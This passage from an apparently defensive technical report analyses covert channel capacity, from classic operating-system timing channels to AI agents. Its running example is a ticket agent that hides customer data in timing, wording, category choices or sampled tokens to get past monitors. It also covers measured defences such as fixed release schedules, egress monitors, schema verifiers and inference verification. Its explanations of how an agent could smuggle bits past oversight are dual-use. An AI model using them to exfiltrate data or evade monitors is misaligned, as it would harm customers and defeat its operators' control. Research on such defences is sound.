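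| Table beforehand | Bit | What the programs do | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | The receiver tries to open a file and fails | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Full | 0 | The sender closes a file, then the receiver opens one and closes it | 6 + 0.2 + 12 + 0.2 = 18.4 |
| Not full | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it | 6 + 12 + 0.2 = 18.2 |
| Not full | 1 | The sender opens a file, then the receiver tries to open one and fails | 6 + 12 + 12 = 30 |

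There are now two counts to keep, because the time left for the rest of the message depends on whether the table is full. Let F(t) be the number of messages of length *t* that start with a full table, and N(t) the number that start with a free slot:

F(t) = F(t − 18) + N(t − 18.4)

N(t) = N(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30)

Both counts eventually grow at the same rate, so F(t) can be written as A·x^t and N(t) as B·x^t. Substituting these and dividing by x^t gives

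A(1 − x^−18) = B·x^−18.4

B(1 − x^−18.2) = A·x^−30

Multiplying the two equations together eliminates A and B:

(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4

The solution is x = 1.0336, and log2(x) is 0.04763 bit per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second. (The value of *x* printed in the handbook has one zero too many after the decimal point, but the capacity is correct.)

Gligor also gives an informal formula that he and Tsai published in 1988:

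B = 1 / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Ts is the average time the sender takes to set the signal, Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read it and get ready for the next one, and Tcs is the time for one switch between programs. Here the three terms are 3.05, 12.1 and 6 milliseconds, which add up to 21.15. The formula gives 47.28 bits per second, slightly less than Millen's method.

The 21.15 milliseconds are the average of the four times in the table. The formula assumes that the sender uses 0s and 1s equally often, whereas Millen's method lets the sender choose a code that avoids the slow 30-millisecond signal. In Gligor's experience with Secure Xenix, the two methods' results differed by at most 20% when 0s and 1s took similar times, but they can differ far more when the times are very unequal. If the ticket agent used gaps of 1 and 59 seconds, the average would give 0.033 bit per second, but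 the capacity is 0.073, more than twice that. An operator who adds a long delay to only one of the signals therefore can't rely on the average to calculate the remaining capacity.

### Why the calculation assumes ideal conditions for the sender

These figures are for a sender and receiver working under ideal conditions. Gligor requires the analyst to assume that the channel has no noise, no other programs are running, and the sender and receiver need no time to synchronise. He acknowledges that other programs can reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, but the reduction depends on the type of system and how busy it is, so nobody can rely on it.

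*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) shows how much other users can affect a channel's capacity, using an imaginary machine that stores a single value, 0 or 1. The value flips each time any of three users enters a command. One user is the sender and another is the receiver, who checks the value from time to time. If the third user does nothing, the receiver can learn 1 bit per check. If the third user is equally likely to enter an odd or an even number of commands between checks, the value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the sender does, so the receiver learns nothing. Between these extremes, the capacity is 1 − H(q) bits per check, where *q* is the probability that the third user enters an even number of commands and H(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the number is even or odd. With q = 0.9, the capacity is 0.53 bit per check.

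The same machine can therefore have a capacity of 0, 0.53 or 1 bit, depending on the activity of a third user who has no part in the leak. If an analyst observed a busy third user and reported a capacity of zero, that figure would be wrong as soon as the user stopped working. It would also be wrong if the receiver knew what the third user had entered and could correct for it.

Engineers can easily underestimate a noisy channel. In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalls telling his colleague Bob Mullen in about 1976 that timing channels on Multics, an early secure operating system, were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen showed him two processes. When someone typed a phrase into one, the other typed it out a few seconds later. The processes communicated at teletype speed by making the system fetch pages of memory and timing how long it took.

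For the ticket agent, ideal conditions mean that the contractor sees the exact release second and every word, and that someone there knows the agent's code. Even if the network sometimes delays tickets by a few seconds, the company should keep the 5.9-bit figure, since the agent could wait for a quiet hour. The company should also verify that the release software restricts tickets to whole seconds. If the agent could choose any millisecond and the contractor had a clock precise enough to tell, each minute would have 60,000 possible release times, and the timing alone would carry 15.9 bits.

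Even when analysts assume ideal conditions, Gligor wants them to measure the fastest operations that a sender could actually use to send the signal. If they time an operation with settings that could not carry the signal, the capacity estimate may be too low, which leaves a leak open, or too high, which leads to delays that slow the system for no benefit. Because switching times vary, he suggests measuring them perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the smallest value. Analysts must also state the machine's configuration, since a different amount of memory can change the result. An agent's operator would likewise need to recalculate the capacity after changing the ticket form or the release software.

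### Channels that nobody listed

The 28.9 bits cover only the three attributes in the calculation. Suppose the ticket form also has an eight-character reference code that the agent fills in, and the analyst left it out because it looked like a routine identifier. Metere notes that each character of base64, a common way of writing data as text, can carry 6 bits. The code could carry 48 bits per ticket, more than all the listed channels combined. The analyst would not discover the omission by checking the calculation or by testing the listed channels, even with working encoders.

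The Secure Xenix work shows how incomplete a matrix can be when the analyst relies on documentation. Gligor compares a matrix for three internal variables, built from the system's reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the operations that could read or change one variable, and a third of those for another. An operator who fills in a matrix from the published description of an agent's tools could easily make the same mistake.

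Gligor points out that even formal specifications often omit the code for performance monitoring, debugging and auditing, because developers regard it as irrelevant to the security policy. But this code may contain variables that a program can use to signal. An operator who adds software to record an agent's actions should therefore search that software for channels too. For instance, if the contractor could see how full the log was, the agent could signal by making unnecessary tool calls to fill it.

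Noninterference analysis, another method on the UC Davis list, can rule out channels without a list of them, including ones nobody has thought of. The analyst tries to prove that, for every possible sequence of inputs, the receiver sees exactly what it would have seen if the sender had never entered anything. If that holds, the sender has no way to signal. Millen proved that the mutual information between the sender's inputs and what the receiver sees is then zero, provided that the sender's inputs are independent of everyone else's. But proving noninterference requires a formal specification or the source code, and Gligor thought it might be impractical to do by hand for a system of significant size. Nobody has a comparable specification of how a language model chooses its words.

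The company could still try to apply this kind of proof to the release software, which is much smaller than the agent. It might show that the category, the release second and the permitted choices of wording are the only things the agent can change in the software's output, though it could not show that the agent has no influence on the contractor, because the agent writes the tickets. The list would then be complete for tickets that pass through the software, but not for any route that bypasses it, such as a shared cache or a second tool with internet access.

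## Slowing timing channels with fuzzy clocks, random delays and fixed release times

A receiver needs two clocks to read a timing signal. One is a series of events that the sender can speed up or slow down, and the other is a steady reference to measure them against. When the ticket agent signals through the release second, the tickets are the first clock and the contractor's own clock is the second. A defender can interfere with either one. In the late 1980s, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, a US computer maker, chose to interfere with the reference clock.

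### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Digital's engineers wanted to run programs of different secrecy levels on one VAX computer and to earn the Orange Book's top rating, A1. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes the result, a layer of software that divided the computer into separate virtual machines. About 40 engineers and managers did their daily work on it.

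Such a computer could have several processors that shared one memory over a single set of wires, called the bus. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains how two programs could signal across it. Each millisecond, the sender signals 1 by flooding the bus with memory requests or 0 by making none. The receiver, on another processor, constantly makes its own requests and times the memory's responses. This carries 1,000 bits per second, and a good pair of programs could exceed that. Gligor considered such channels impractical to audit, so the engineers needed a way to slow this one down.

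Fuzzy time, which Hu (1992) first presented in 1991, makes every clock that a program can use noisy. A program can treat any regular event as a clock, such as a timer signal or a disk finishing its work. The kernel therefore held all such events back and delivered them together at the next tick of a fuzzy clock, which ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The kernel also rounded the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second.

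(Gray also quotes a range of 1 to 19 milliseconds, with an average of 10. Hu used separate ticks for incoming and outgoing events, and the two averages agree if these alternated.)

With fuzzy time, the receiver got about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. The sender could put more information into each reading by using more than two levels of bus traffic, but it would need 2^20, or about a million, distinguishable levels to make up for the twentyfold slowdown. The sender also could no longer synchronize with the receiver's readings, because each processor had its own fuzzy clock. If the sender changed from busy to idle between two of the receiver's ticks, the receiver got a mixture of both.

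The kernel's developers reported that fuzzy time used only 5 to 6% of processor capacity in their benchmarks. This was small compared with the slowdown from the kernel as a whole, which ran at 30 to 90% of the capacity of VMS, Digital's ordinary operating system. But Gray points out that this figure measures how much work the computer completed, not how long a user waited. A program's disk request was delayed until one tick on the way out, and the reply was delayed until another on the way back. A database that makes many small requests could become much slower, and nobody had measured by how much.

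Gray calculated that fuzzy time also required the kernel to have more than 1,400 random bits per second. Its designers settled for a lower-quality random number generator to keep up. An attacker who could predict the ticks, or work them out afterwards, could undo much of the protection.

Karger and colleagues list a privilege that let a user turn the covert channel defences on or off, so anyone relying on a capacity figure would also need to know whether the defences were on.

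### How much still leaked

Hu claimed that fuzzy time reduced the bus channel to less than ten bits per second. To test this, his team wrote a sender and a receiver, ran them on the real system and measured their speed. Gray considered this a useful test, but it gives only a lower limit on the channel's capacity. If one pair of programs sends eight bits per second, the capacity is at least eight, and a better pair might send more.

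Gray wanted to calculate the capacity but could not. Hu told him that the team had believed the problem was intractable, and Gray came to agree. Each reading depends on all the bus traffic since the previous tick, which comes at a random time, so an analyst has to consider whole sequences of traffic instead of treating each millisecond separately. Even if the sender only chooses between busy and idle each millisecond, there are 2^100 possible sequences for a tenth of a second, and the analyst would have to find the best probability distribution over them.

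Trostle (1993) modelled a computer with fuzzy time and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or one bit per incoming tick. That is at least five times Hu's figure. The two figures may describe different leaks, since Trostle's proposed remedies include redesigning the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. His result still suggests that the whole system could leak faster than the bus test implied.

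In a second paper, *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, Gray (1993) found a way around part of the difficulty. He showed that the channel's capacity depends on what the analyst assumes about the programs' environment, much as the capacity of Millen's imaginary machine depended on a third user. Strong assumptions lead to the intractable problem, but Gray could calculate the capacity under the weakest assumption, and that result is an upper bound on the capacity under all the others. An operator who has to defend a figure should prefer such a bound to a more realistic number that nobody can calculate.

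Gray's first paper also proposes probabilistic partitioning, chosen partly because its capacity is easy to calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit puts the bus into one of two modes. In the ordinary mode, the processors compete for the bus and can signal to each other. The secure mode prevents this by giving each processor a fixed share of bus time, needed or not. Gray assumed that a receiver could distinguish 100 levels of traffic. With the bus always in the ordinary mode, the capacity is then 100 × log2(100), or about 664 bits per second. Reducing the time spent in that mode reduces the capacity almost in proportion.

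The designer can use this to calculate exactly how much performance she must give up for a given level of security. To get below 10 bits per second, she would have to allow competition for the bus only about 1.5% of the time. On a computer with four processors, a program could then use barely more than a quarter of the bus, even if the other three processors were idle. The method also requires special hardware and protects only the bus. Fuzzy time slows every timing channel that depends on the kernel's clocks, including ones that nobody has found, but its designers could not say exactly how much bandwidth remained.

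### Rebuilding a clock from other events

Web browsers later adopted a similar defence. A malicious website can run a script on a visitor's computer, time certain operations and infer private information from the results. *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks* reports that all major browsers responded to the first such attacks by giving scripts a less precise clock. Researchers then got around this by building precise clocks out of imprecise ones.

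One way for a script to measure time more finely than the browser's coarse clock is to count repetitions of a simple loop. Suppose the script can repeat the loop 1,000 times between two ticks. It starts the loop when the event it wants to time occurs and counts until the next tick. If it counts 300 repetitions, the event happened 30% of the interval before the tick. In another version, a separate process does nothing but count.

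A coarser clock can leak more than a finer one even without any such trick. Suppose an operation takes two seconds if the secret is no and three if it is yes, and the receiver starts timing when the clock reads zero. A clock that advances every two seconds shows 2 in both cases. A clock that advances every three seconds shows 0 for no and 3 for yes, which reveals the secret. Vasilikos and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the system's timing is not random and the new interval is a multiple of the old one. An operator of such a system can therefore coarsen a clock from one second to ten without increasing the leak, but going from two seconds to three may increase it.

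A coarse clock seems well suited to AI agents. A language model has no clock of its own and learns the time from text in its context. Most of an agent's steps take seconds, so it needs less precise timing than a processor does. Suppose the company has a second agent that can browse the web but may not see customer records, and both agents share a queue for tool calls. The ticket agent could signal by filling the queue, and the web agent could read the signal from how long its calls took. If the company delivered tool results to the web agent only every ten seconds, each call would take about five seconds longer on average, and the web agent would get at most six readings a minute.

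Six readings a minute is still 8,640 a day. At one bit each, they could carry the phone numbers of about 260 customers.

Tool results can also contain times. A web page usually comes with the time the server sent it, a file has a modification time, and a log has a time on every line. The web agent could request a page from an outside server before and after its call to the shared queue, then compare the server's two timestamps. Holding the results until the next ten-second tick would not help, because the server would already have recorded the times. The company would have to find and round the timestamps in everything the agent reads, including any that an accomplice's server had disguised as a product code. If the web agent can run programs, it can also measure time by counting loops, as the browser scripts did. The company would then have to treat those programs as Digital's kernel treated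 its virtual machines, and control every event they could use as a clock.

A fuzzy clock doesn't stop the contractor, who can time the tickets with a wristwatch. Vasilikos and colleagues note that the defence works only against an attacker on the same system, since a defender can't control a remote attacker's clock. To limit what the release second reveals, the company has to change when the tickets are released.

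### Random delays

The release software could hold each ticket for a random time before sending it. The effect depends on how long the delays are compared with the agent's choice of times.

Suppose the agent can hand over a ticket at any whole second from 0 to *A*, and the software then adds a delay from 0 to *w* − 1 seconds, with all *w* delays equally likely. The contractor sees only the sum. Mutual information is the same whichever end of the channel one starts from, so it can be written as

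I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

X is the second the agent chose and Y is the second at which the ticket went out. If the contractor somehow knew X, only the delay would remain uncertain, so H(Y|X) = log2(w). There are A + w possible release seconds, so H(Y) cannot exceed log2(A + w). The capacity is therefore at most

log2(A + w) − log2(w) = log2(1 + A/w)

The agent can reach this limit when *A*/*w* is a whole number by using only the seconds 0, *w*, 2*w* and so on up to *A*. The delays are too short to move a ticket from one of these seconds to the next, so the contractor can always tell which second the agent chose.

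For the ticket agent, let both *A* and *w* be 30. The agent hands over each ticket between second 0 and second 30, and the software adds 0 to 29 seconds. The agent can do no better than choose between the two ends. A ticket handed over at second 0 goes out in the first half of the minute, and one handed over at second 30 goes out in the second half. The capacity is therefore log2(2) = 1 bit per ticket, down from 5.9. Giving the agent fewer seconds to choose from accounts for about 1 bit of the 4.9-bit reduction, and the delay accounts for the rest.

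If the delays are longer than the agent's range of times, the formula is only an upper bound. Suppose *A* is still 30 but there are 60 possible delays. A ticket from second 0 now goes out between seconds 0 and 59, and one from second 30 goes out between seconds 30 and 89. The contractor can identify a ticket that arrives before second 30 or after second 59, but learns nothing from one in between. The contractor can therefore identify half the tickets, so each carries 0.5 bit on average. In general, the capacity is A/w bits when *w* is at least *A*, and no other choice of times lets the agent send more.

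| Delay added (seconds) | Average delay (seconds) | Bits per ticket when A = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0 to 9 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 to 14 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 0 to 29 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 to 59 | 29.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 299 | 149.5 | 0.1 |

The first few seconds of delay reduce the leak the most. After that, the company has to double the delay each time it wants to halve the leak, and the leak never reaches zero. At 0.1 bit per ticket and one ticket a minute, the agent could still send 144 bits a day, even though the average ticket would arrive two and a half minutes late.

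These figures also assume that nobody else can learn the delays. If the delays were predictable, the contractor could subtract them from the release times to recover the original signal, or the agent could choose its own times to compensate. The software therefore needs a good random number generator, which is easier to provide for one ticket a minute than for the VAX kernel's hundred ticks a second. As with shuffled fields, the log should also keep the agent's original choice, which here is the second at which it handed over each ticket.

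### Rounding and fixed release times

Rounding seems simpler than adding noise. If the software sent each ticket at the next multiple of ten seconds, the agent could choose from six release times in a minute instead of 60, and the timing would carry log2(6) = 2.6 bits.

In a 2026 test of release software for agents, Metere used a sender that hid bits in the gaps between messages and a matching receiver that tried to recover them. Rounding send times to a grid left about one fifth of the channel's capacity, because gaps shorter than the grid interval still had some effect.

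For example, suppose a gap of two seconds means 0, a gap of five means 1, and the software rounds times to ten seconds. Messages two seconds apart land in different ten-second slots a fifth of the time, and messages five seconds apart do so half the time, so a receiver that sees two messages in different slots does better to guess 1. If the sender ignores the slot boundaries, it gets only about 0.07 bit through per gap. A sender that knew where the boundaries were could choose whether two messages landed in the same slot or different ones, and send a whole bit.

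Metere's strongest setting released messages at a fixed pace, and the measured leak fell to zero. On its own, this result shows only that one sender failed, as Hu's did. But a schedule set in advance is also supported by an argument that fuzzy time lacked. If every ticket goes out exactly on the minute, the contractor sees the same release second whatever the agent does, so even a cleverer code can't use the release second to send information.

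The setting Metere describes keeps messages at least one interval apart, which defeats an agent that sends quickly, but a patient agent could still signal by leaving longer gaps. Under a schedule of one ticket a minute, the ticket agent can do the same by leaving a minute empty.

The choice between sending a ticket and not sending one can carry up to 1 bit per minute, separate from anything carried by the tickets' contents. The company could fill the empty minutes with dummy tickets, and Metere's software can generate filler messages, though it does not do so by default. Filler works well against an eavesdropper who sees encrypted messages and can't tell which are real, but it works badly against the contractor, who has to know which tickets to ignore and can therefore treat a dummy as no ticket.

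The release software must also finish its own work before the minute is up. If a long summary took longer to check and went out a few milliseconds late, the agent would have a new timing channel. The company can avoid this by preparing each ticket well ahead of its release.

For the ticket agent, fixed release is better than a long random delay. A ticket waits half a minute on average and never more than a minute, which a support contractor will hardly notice. The release second carries 0 bits, so the total falls from 28.9 to 23.0 bits per ticket. The agent can still signal by leaving a minute empty, but this adds almost nothing to the total. An assistant that talks to customers by phone could not wait up to a minute between sentences.

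### The NRL Pump

A fixed schedule can waste time when the sender's or receiver's speed varies. In the 1990s, Kang and Moskowitz at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed the Pump, a device that adjusts its timing to the traffic but limits how much the adjustments reveal.

The Pump passes messages from a less secret system to a more secret one. This direction is permitted, but the sender needs an acknowledgement that each message has arrived, and acknowledgements travel the other way. If a program on the more secret system sends them directly, it can signal to the less secret system by varying how quickly it responds. Without acknowledgements, messages would be lost whenever the more secret system fell behind.

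The Pump stores each message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay. It sets the average delay to match the average time the secret side has recently taken to accept messages. If the secret side slows down for a while, the Pump acknowledges more slowly too, so the sender sends more slowly before the buffer overflows.

The ticket agent would need something similar if the contractor sent it progress reports and waited for a receipt. Suppose the agent normally takes one second to accept a report, and the Pump averages the last 20 times. If the agent takes two seconds over one report to signal yes, the average rises from 1 second to 1.05 seconds. The contractor sees only random delays scattered around that average, so it can't reliably detect the change. The agent would have to slow down over many reports to send one readable bit. The channel stays open because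 the average still depends on the agent. Averaging over more reports makes the channel slower, but it also makes the Pump slower to respond when the agent is really busy.

### Predictive mitigation

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, describe software that predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them on a fixed schedule based on those predictions. As long as the predictions hold, the timing reveals nothing new. The software changes the schedule only when an output is not ready on time. It then switches to a slower one, and anyone watching learns something from the miss. Askarov and colleagues show that such software can keep the leak through timing within any given bound, with some loss of performance.

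Under an ordinary fixed schedule, the ticket agent can choose each minute whether to send a ticket, which gives it up to 10,080 bits a week. Suppose the software instead starts with a one-minute interval and doubles it after every miss, when a release time arrives and the agent has sent no ticket. The first miss takes at least 1 minute, the second at least 2 more, the third at least 4 more, and so on. Thirteen misses take at least 8,191 minutes and fourteen at least 16,383, which is longer than a week, so the agent can miss at most 13 releases in a week.

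The contractor can work out the whole pattern of release times from when the misses happened. A week has at most 13 misses, and each one either falls in one of the 10,080 minutes or does not happen. That allows at most 10,081^13 patterns, so the release times can leak at most about 173 bits in a week. For a year, the limits are 19 misses and about 361 bits. The total grows slowly, roughly with the square of the logarithm of the running time. A random delay that leaves 0.1 bit per ticket leaks less at first, but at one ticket a minute it passes 361 bits within three days.

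An agent that used up its 13 misses would be almost useless by the end, with more than five days between releases. The company would certainly notice, and so could detect the leak without a log of the timing. But an honest agent would be slowed in the same way if customers reported no faults for an afternoon. The software would have to tell a late agent from one with nothing to do, without relying on the agent's word.

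A system can set release times by starting the clock at each request and predicting how long the answer will take. Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extend this method to systems that answer several types of request. If one late answer slows the schedule for every type, the limit on the leak stays low but the whole system may become slow. Giving each type its own schedule means a late answer delays only requests of that type, but the possible leak grows with the number of types. For example, if an agent had 20 tools, each with its own schedule and a limit of 173 bits a week, an outsider who could watch all of them could receive up to 3,460 bits a week.

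## Restricting the choices an agent has in messages, tool calls and sampled text

Even with fixed release times, each of the ticket agent's tickets can carry up to 23 hidden bits, 3 through the category and 20 through the wording. Content can carry hidden bits only where the agent has a free choice, so a defender can lower the capacity by removing choices. An honest agent has no use for some choices, such as whether to include invisible characters, but others, such as how to describe a fault, are the reason for using a language model.

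### From invisible characters to random noise

The easiest measure is canonicalization, rewriting equivalent forms of a message into one standard form. Software can delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones and put named fields in a fixed order. Someone reading English text will notice no difference, but these changes can damage text in other languages. Metere treats zero-width characters as having no legitimate use in an agent's text, but standard Persian spelling uses one of them, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones can corrupt a Russian customer's name.

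Software can also restrict a field to a list of allowed values. In an example from Tailor, an agent has to name a tool, a priority and a decision. If the system accepts both "report" and "notify" for the same action, the choice between them can carry a bit. Allowing only one name for each action removes that bit without limiting what the agent can do. Shortening the list of actions does limit the agent. Similarly, the ticket agent has to put a fault that fits none of its eight categories under the nearest one, and the contractor may send the wrong specialist.

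Standardizing the wording removes choices between phrases that mean the same thing. Metere's software has fixed rules for which synonym to use, whether to write "don't" or "do not", and whether to use the active or passive voice. He tested it on four channels that hide bits in such choices, with 40 trials each. The receiver recovered essentially every bit without the rules, but was right only 51.6% of the time with them, which is no better than chance. The rules cover only the choices they were written for, so the agent can still decide which fact to mention first. They can also erase distinctions that matter, for example if an engineer uses "fault" and "failure" to mean different things.

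A second language model can rewrite the text to remove choices that nobody has listed, such as tone or the order of clauses. Metere offers this as an option, with a fixed prompt to rephrase the message. He expects it to be stronger than the rules, but he left it out of his benchmark because its output varies from run to run. Rewriting adds delay and expense, and the rewriting model might follow instructions hidden in the message. If the model is unavailable, the message is sent without the rewrite, so an attacker who could overload the model could disable the defence.

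Even a perfect paraphrase has to keep the meaning, so it can't remove a signal that lies in what the agent chose to report. Tailor compared several treatments of messages between agents, using a measure called decoder advantage. This is how much more often a program guesses the hidden information correctly when it uses the messages than when it always guesses the most common value.

| Treatment of messages | Decoder advantage | Usefulness score | Tasks exactly right |
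|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.705 | 62.5% |
| Audit only | 0.315 | 0.705 | 62.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.241 | 0.704 | 59.7% |
| Sanitizing | 0.181 | 0.800 | 74.8% |
| Fixed schema | 0.000 | 0.900 | 83.3% |

Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the advantage. A fixed schema, which sets a message's fields and their permitted values, removed all of it and made the messages more useful, perhaps because the tasks had structured answers. Auditing the messages without blocking any had no effect on the leak.

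Random noise costs the most, because it makes some messages wrong. Suppose the release software gives a share *e* of the tickets a wrong category, picked at random from the other seven. The capacity of the category field is then

3 − H(e) − e × log2(7)

H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a ticket's category is wrong. If one ticket in ten has the wrong category, the capacity falls only from 3 bits to 2.25. To reduce it to 1 bit, the company would have to mislabel about 37% of its tickets. Merging the eight categories into two would also reduce it to 1 bit, and every ticket's category would still be correct, though less specific.

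### Metere's egress monitor

Metere combines most of these measures in a monitor that checks everything an agent sends. His company, Enclawed, builds the product he tested.

All outgoing text passes through one point, where stages process it in a fixed order. The canonicalizer comes first, so that every later stage receives text in standard form. The next three stages look for passwords and other sensitive values, estimate how much hidden data the text could hold, and flag messages that repeat an earlier one with cosmetic changes. These detection stages come before the stages that alter the wording, so they measure what the agent tried to send. The next stage standardizes spacing and punctuation. Metere calls it a "noise injector", but it adds no random noise. The rules for wording or the rewriting model come next, and the timing controls come last because they can schedule only a finished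 message.

Each stage can pass a message, change it, delay it or cancel it, and no later stage can reverse a cancellation. If a stage crashes while enforcing its rule, the monitor cancels the message.

The monitor also keeps a capacity budget for each destination, which limits how many bits an agent may leak there over a given period. The budget works like a bucket of bits that refills at a steady rate. Suppose the contractor's bucket holds 900 bits. A ticket with 50 characters of base64 could hide up to 300 bits, at 6 per character, so three such tickets would empty the bucket. The monitor would then delay or cancel further suspicious tickets until the bucket refilled.

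Metere deliberately sets the estimates high, so a harmless attachment or a random identifier also uses up the budget. A more serious weakness is that the budget limits only the bits the scanner detects. An agent that signals through its choice of facts may produce ordinary-looking prose, in which the scanner counts few bits. With a form as simple as the ticket agent's, the company could instead deduct the full capacity it has calculated for every ticket.

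Metere tested the text channels with working encoders and decoders, running 20 trials per channel in each of two settings. In the default setting, the canonicalizer and the password check enforced their rules, while the other stages only logged what they would have done. Channels that used invisible characters, look-alike letters, text-direction controls and field order carried nothing. Spacing, repeated punctuation, synonyms and base64 still carried their full payload, although the monitor flagged them in every trial. The mean reduction in capacity was 60.2% in this setting and 100% when every stage enforced its rules.

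The 60.2% is hard to check because Metere says the mean covers eleven channels but gives only nine individual results for the default setting, and those average 55.6%. He also lists spacing among the things the canonicalizer standardizes, yet the spacing channel stayed fully open while the canonicalizer was enforcing. The 100% applies only to the encoders he wrote, so it doesn't cover a signal in, say, the order of the facts.

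Enforcement is off by default because the stricter stages can damage legitimate messages, such as a long block of code or a carefully formatted table. Metere suggests that operators watch the flags for a while before turning on enforcement one destination at a time. Until they do, suspicious messages are logged but still reach the receiver. The text monitor also can't inspect a message's interactive elements, such as buttons, or its delivery information, so those need separate checks.

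### Tailor's verifier and its two bounds

Tailor's protocol rejects every message that does not meet a full specification, whereas Metere's monitor looks for things to remove. The protocol covers agents that work from a shared record, and a message enters that record only if a small program, the verifier, accepts it.

The sender reduces its intended message to a small structured object, which Tailor calls the latent representation. A fixed procedure then turns this object into text. The verifier checks that the message follows the current policy, that its fields are in standard form with permitted values, and that it links correctly to the previous message. It also checks a cryptographic proof, or a certificate from trusted hardware, that the sender followed the procedure. These checks are deterministic, so the same message in the same context always gets the same result.

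When several messages are equally acceptable, the protocol also uses a public random number that the sender can't choose to decide between them, so redrafting doesn't help. This guards against the method used in Pandey and colleagues' routing experiment, where the sender drafted up to 16 replies and sent the first that matched the secret.

Tailor proves an upper bound on what the accepted messages can reveal:

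I(S; T | A, R) ≤ the sum over all turns of [I(S; Z | C) + r]

S is the secret and T is the full set of accepted messages. A is the information the sender may use openly, and R is the public random numbers. Z is the structured object for one turn, and C consists of A, R and all the earlier messages. The last term, *r*, is the residual, an allowance the operator declares for anything the checks do not fully control, such as timing, tool calls and effects on the environment. If each object could reveal 2 bits and the operator declared a residual of half a bit per turn, 100 turns could leak at most 250 bits.

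The proof of the bound assumes that the declared residuals are large enough. If the operator declared half a bit for timing but the agent could choose any second in the minute, the true residual would be 5.9 bits and the bound would be false. The operator therefore still has to find the channels and calculate their capacity before using the theorem.

Tailor's lower bound is that a free choice among M acceptable alternatives can carry at least log2(M) bits. This applies to plans as well as wording. If an agent books repair visits and four appointment times would suit the customer equally well, it can send 2 bits by choosing among them. Stricter format rules don't prevent this, because all four bookings satisfy them.

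To get below 2 bits, the operator has to take the decision away from the agent, for example with a rule that it must always choose the earliest suitable time. Something other than the agent must also determine which times are suitable, because otherwise the agent could signal by claiming that the first two were taken. The customer loses little from this rule, but in a task where the agent's judgement matters, a rule that settles every choice leaves the agent with nothing to do.

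Tailor's measurements fit this result fairly well. In tests with small open models, decoder advantage was about 0.35 for planning and negotiation, where many answers are acceptable, and only 0.02 for summarization. In more controlled tests with the checks fully enforced, the advantage was zero.

With a full proof for every message, the median delay was 27.53 seconds per turn. That fits within the ticket agent's minute but is too slow for a conversation. Tailor also tested proving only about one turn in six, which cut the median delay on the turns without a proof to 0.327 milliseconds. The verifier still applies its other checks to those turns, but it has no proof that the sender followed the procedure.

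### Limits from a tool interface

An agent that can act only by calling tools has a limited set of actions. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, derives a simple bound from this. Suppose the software between the agent and its tools recognises a set D of permitted actions, written |D| for their number, and refuses everything else. However the agent phrases its request, the outcome is one of the |D| actions or a refusal, so each call can carry at most

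log2(|D| + 1) bits

If D is the set of permitted actions, each call has only |D| + 1 possible results. With seven permitted actions, the limit is therefore log2(8) = 3 bits per call. This holds however the agent works internally and however many requests it could have written, because processing a message can't add information to it.

The formula counts only the agent's choice of action, not the text it supplies with the action. The ticket agent has two permitted actions, looking up a customer and filing a ticket, so the formula gives a limit of log2(3) = 1.58 bits per call. But a ticket can carry 23 bits because the agent fills in the category and summary. Metere's guarantee also doesn't cover messages the agent sends without calling a tool.

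An operator can apply the bound correctly by counting each permitted combination of an action and its contents as a separate action. If the company wrote eight complete tickets in advance and let the agent only choose one, |D| would be 8, but the agent could not describe anything the company had not foreseen.

### Randomness in sampled text

Free text also involves a choice that the agent may not control. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. An attacker who controls the server can instead choose tokens that encode hidden data. If "broken" and "faulty" are equally likely, the attacker can pick "broken" for 0 and "faulty" for 1. If the hidden data is encrypted, it looks random, so each word still appears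 about as often as it would in normal output.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies a server that uses this method to steal the model by hiding its weights, the numbers that define it, in replies to users. Computers usually generate random draws from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the draws. The proposed defence relies on this repeatability. A log keeps every input, output and seed, and a separate trusted server checks a random sample. It feeds each finished reply through the model in a single pass and tests, at each position, whether the seed would have selected the token that the user received. This takes much less computing than generating the reply again.

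The first server still has some choice because two honest runs do not always agree. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order in which a busy server adds numbers can change the last digits, so two runs may pick different tokens when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left about 2% of tokens undetermined. The checker therefore has to accept more than one token at some positions, and the hidden data, in bits, cannot exceed the sum of log2(number of accepted tokens) over all positions.

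In a ticket summary of 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens, 2% is 2.6 undetermined positions. With two acceptable tokens at each, the server could hide about 2.6 bits. This is a rough estimate, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties.

In a test with Qwen3-30B-A3B on replies to 500 prompts from real conversations, the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the original amount. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is less clear, since the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

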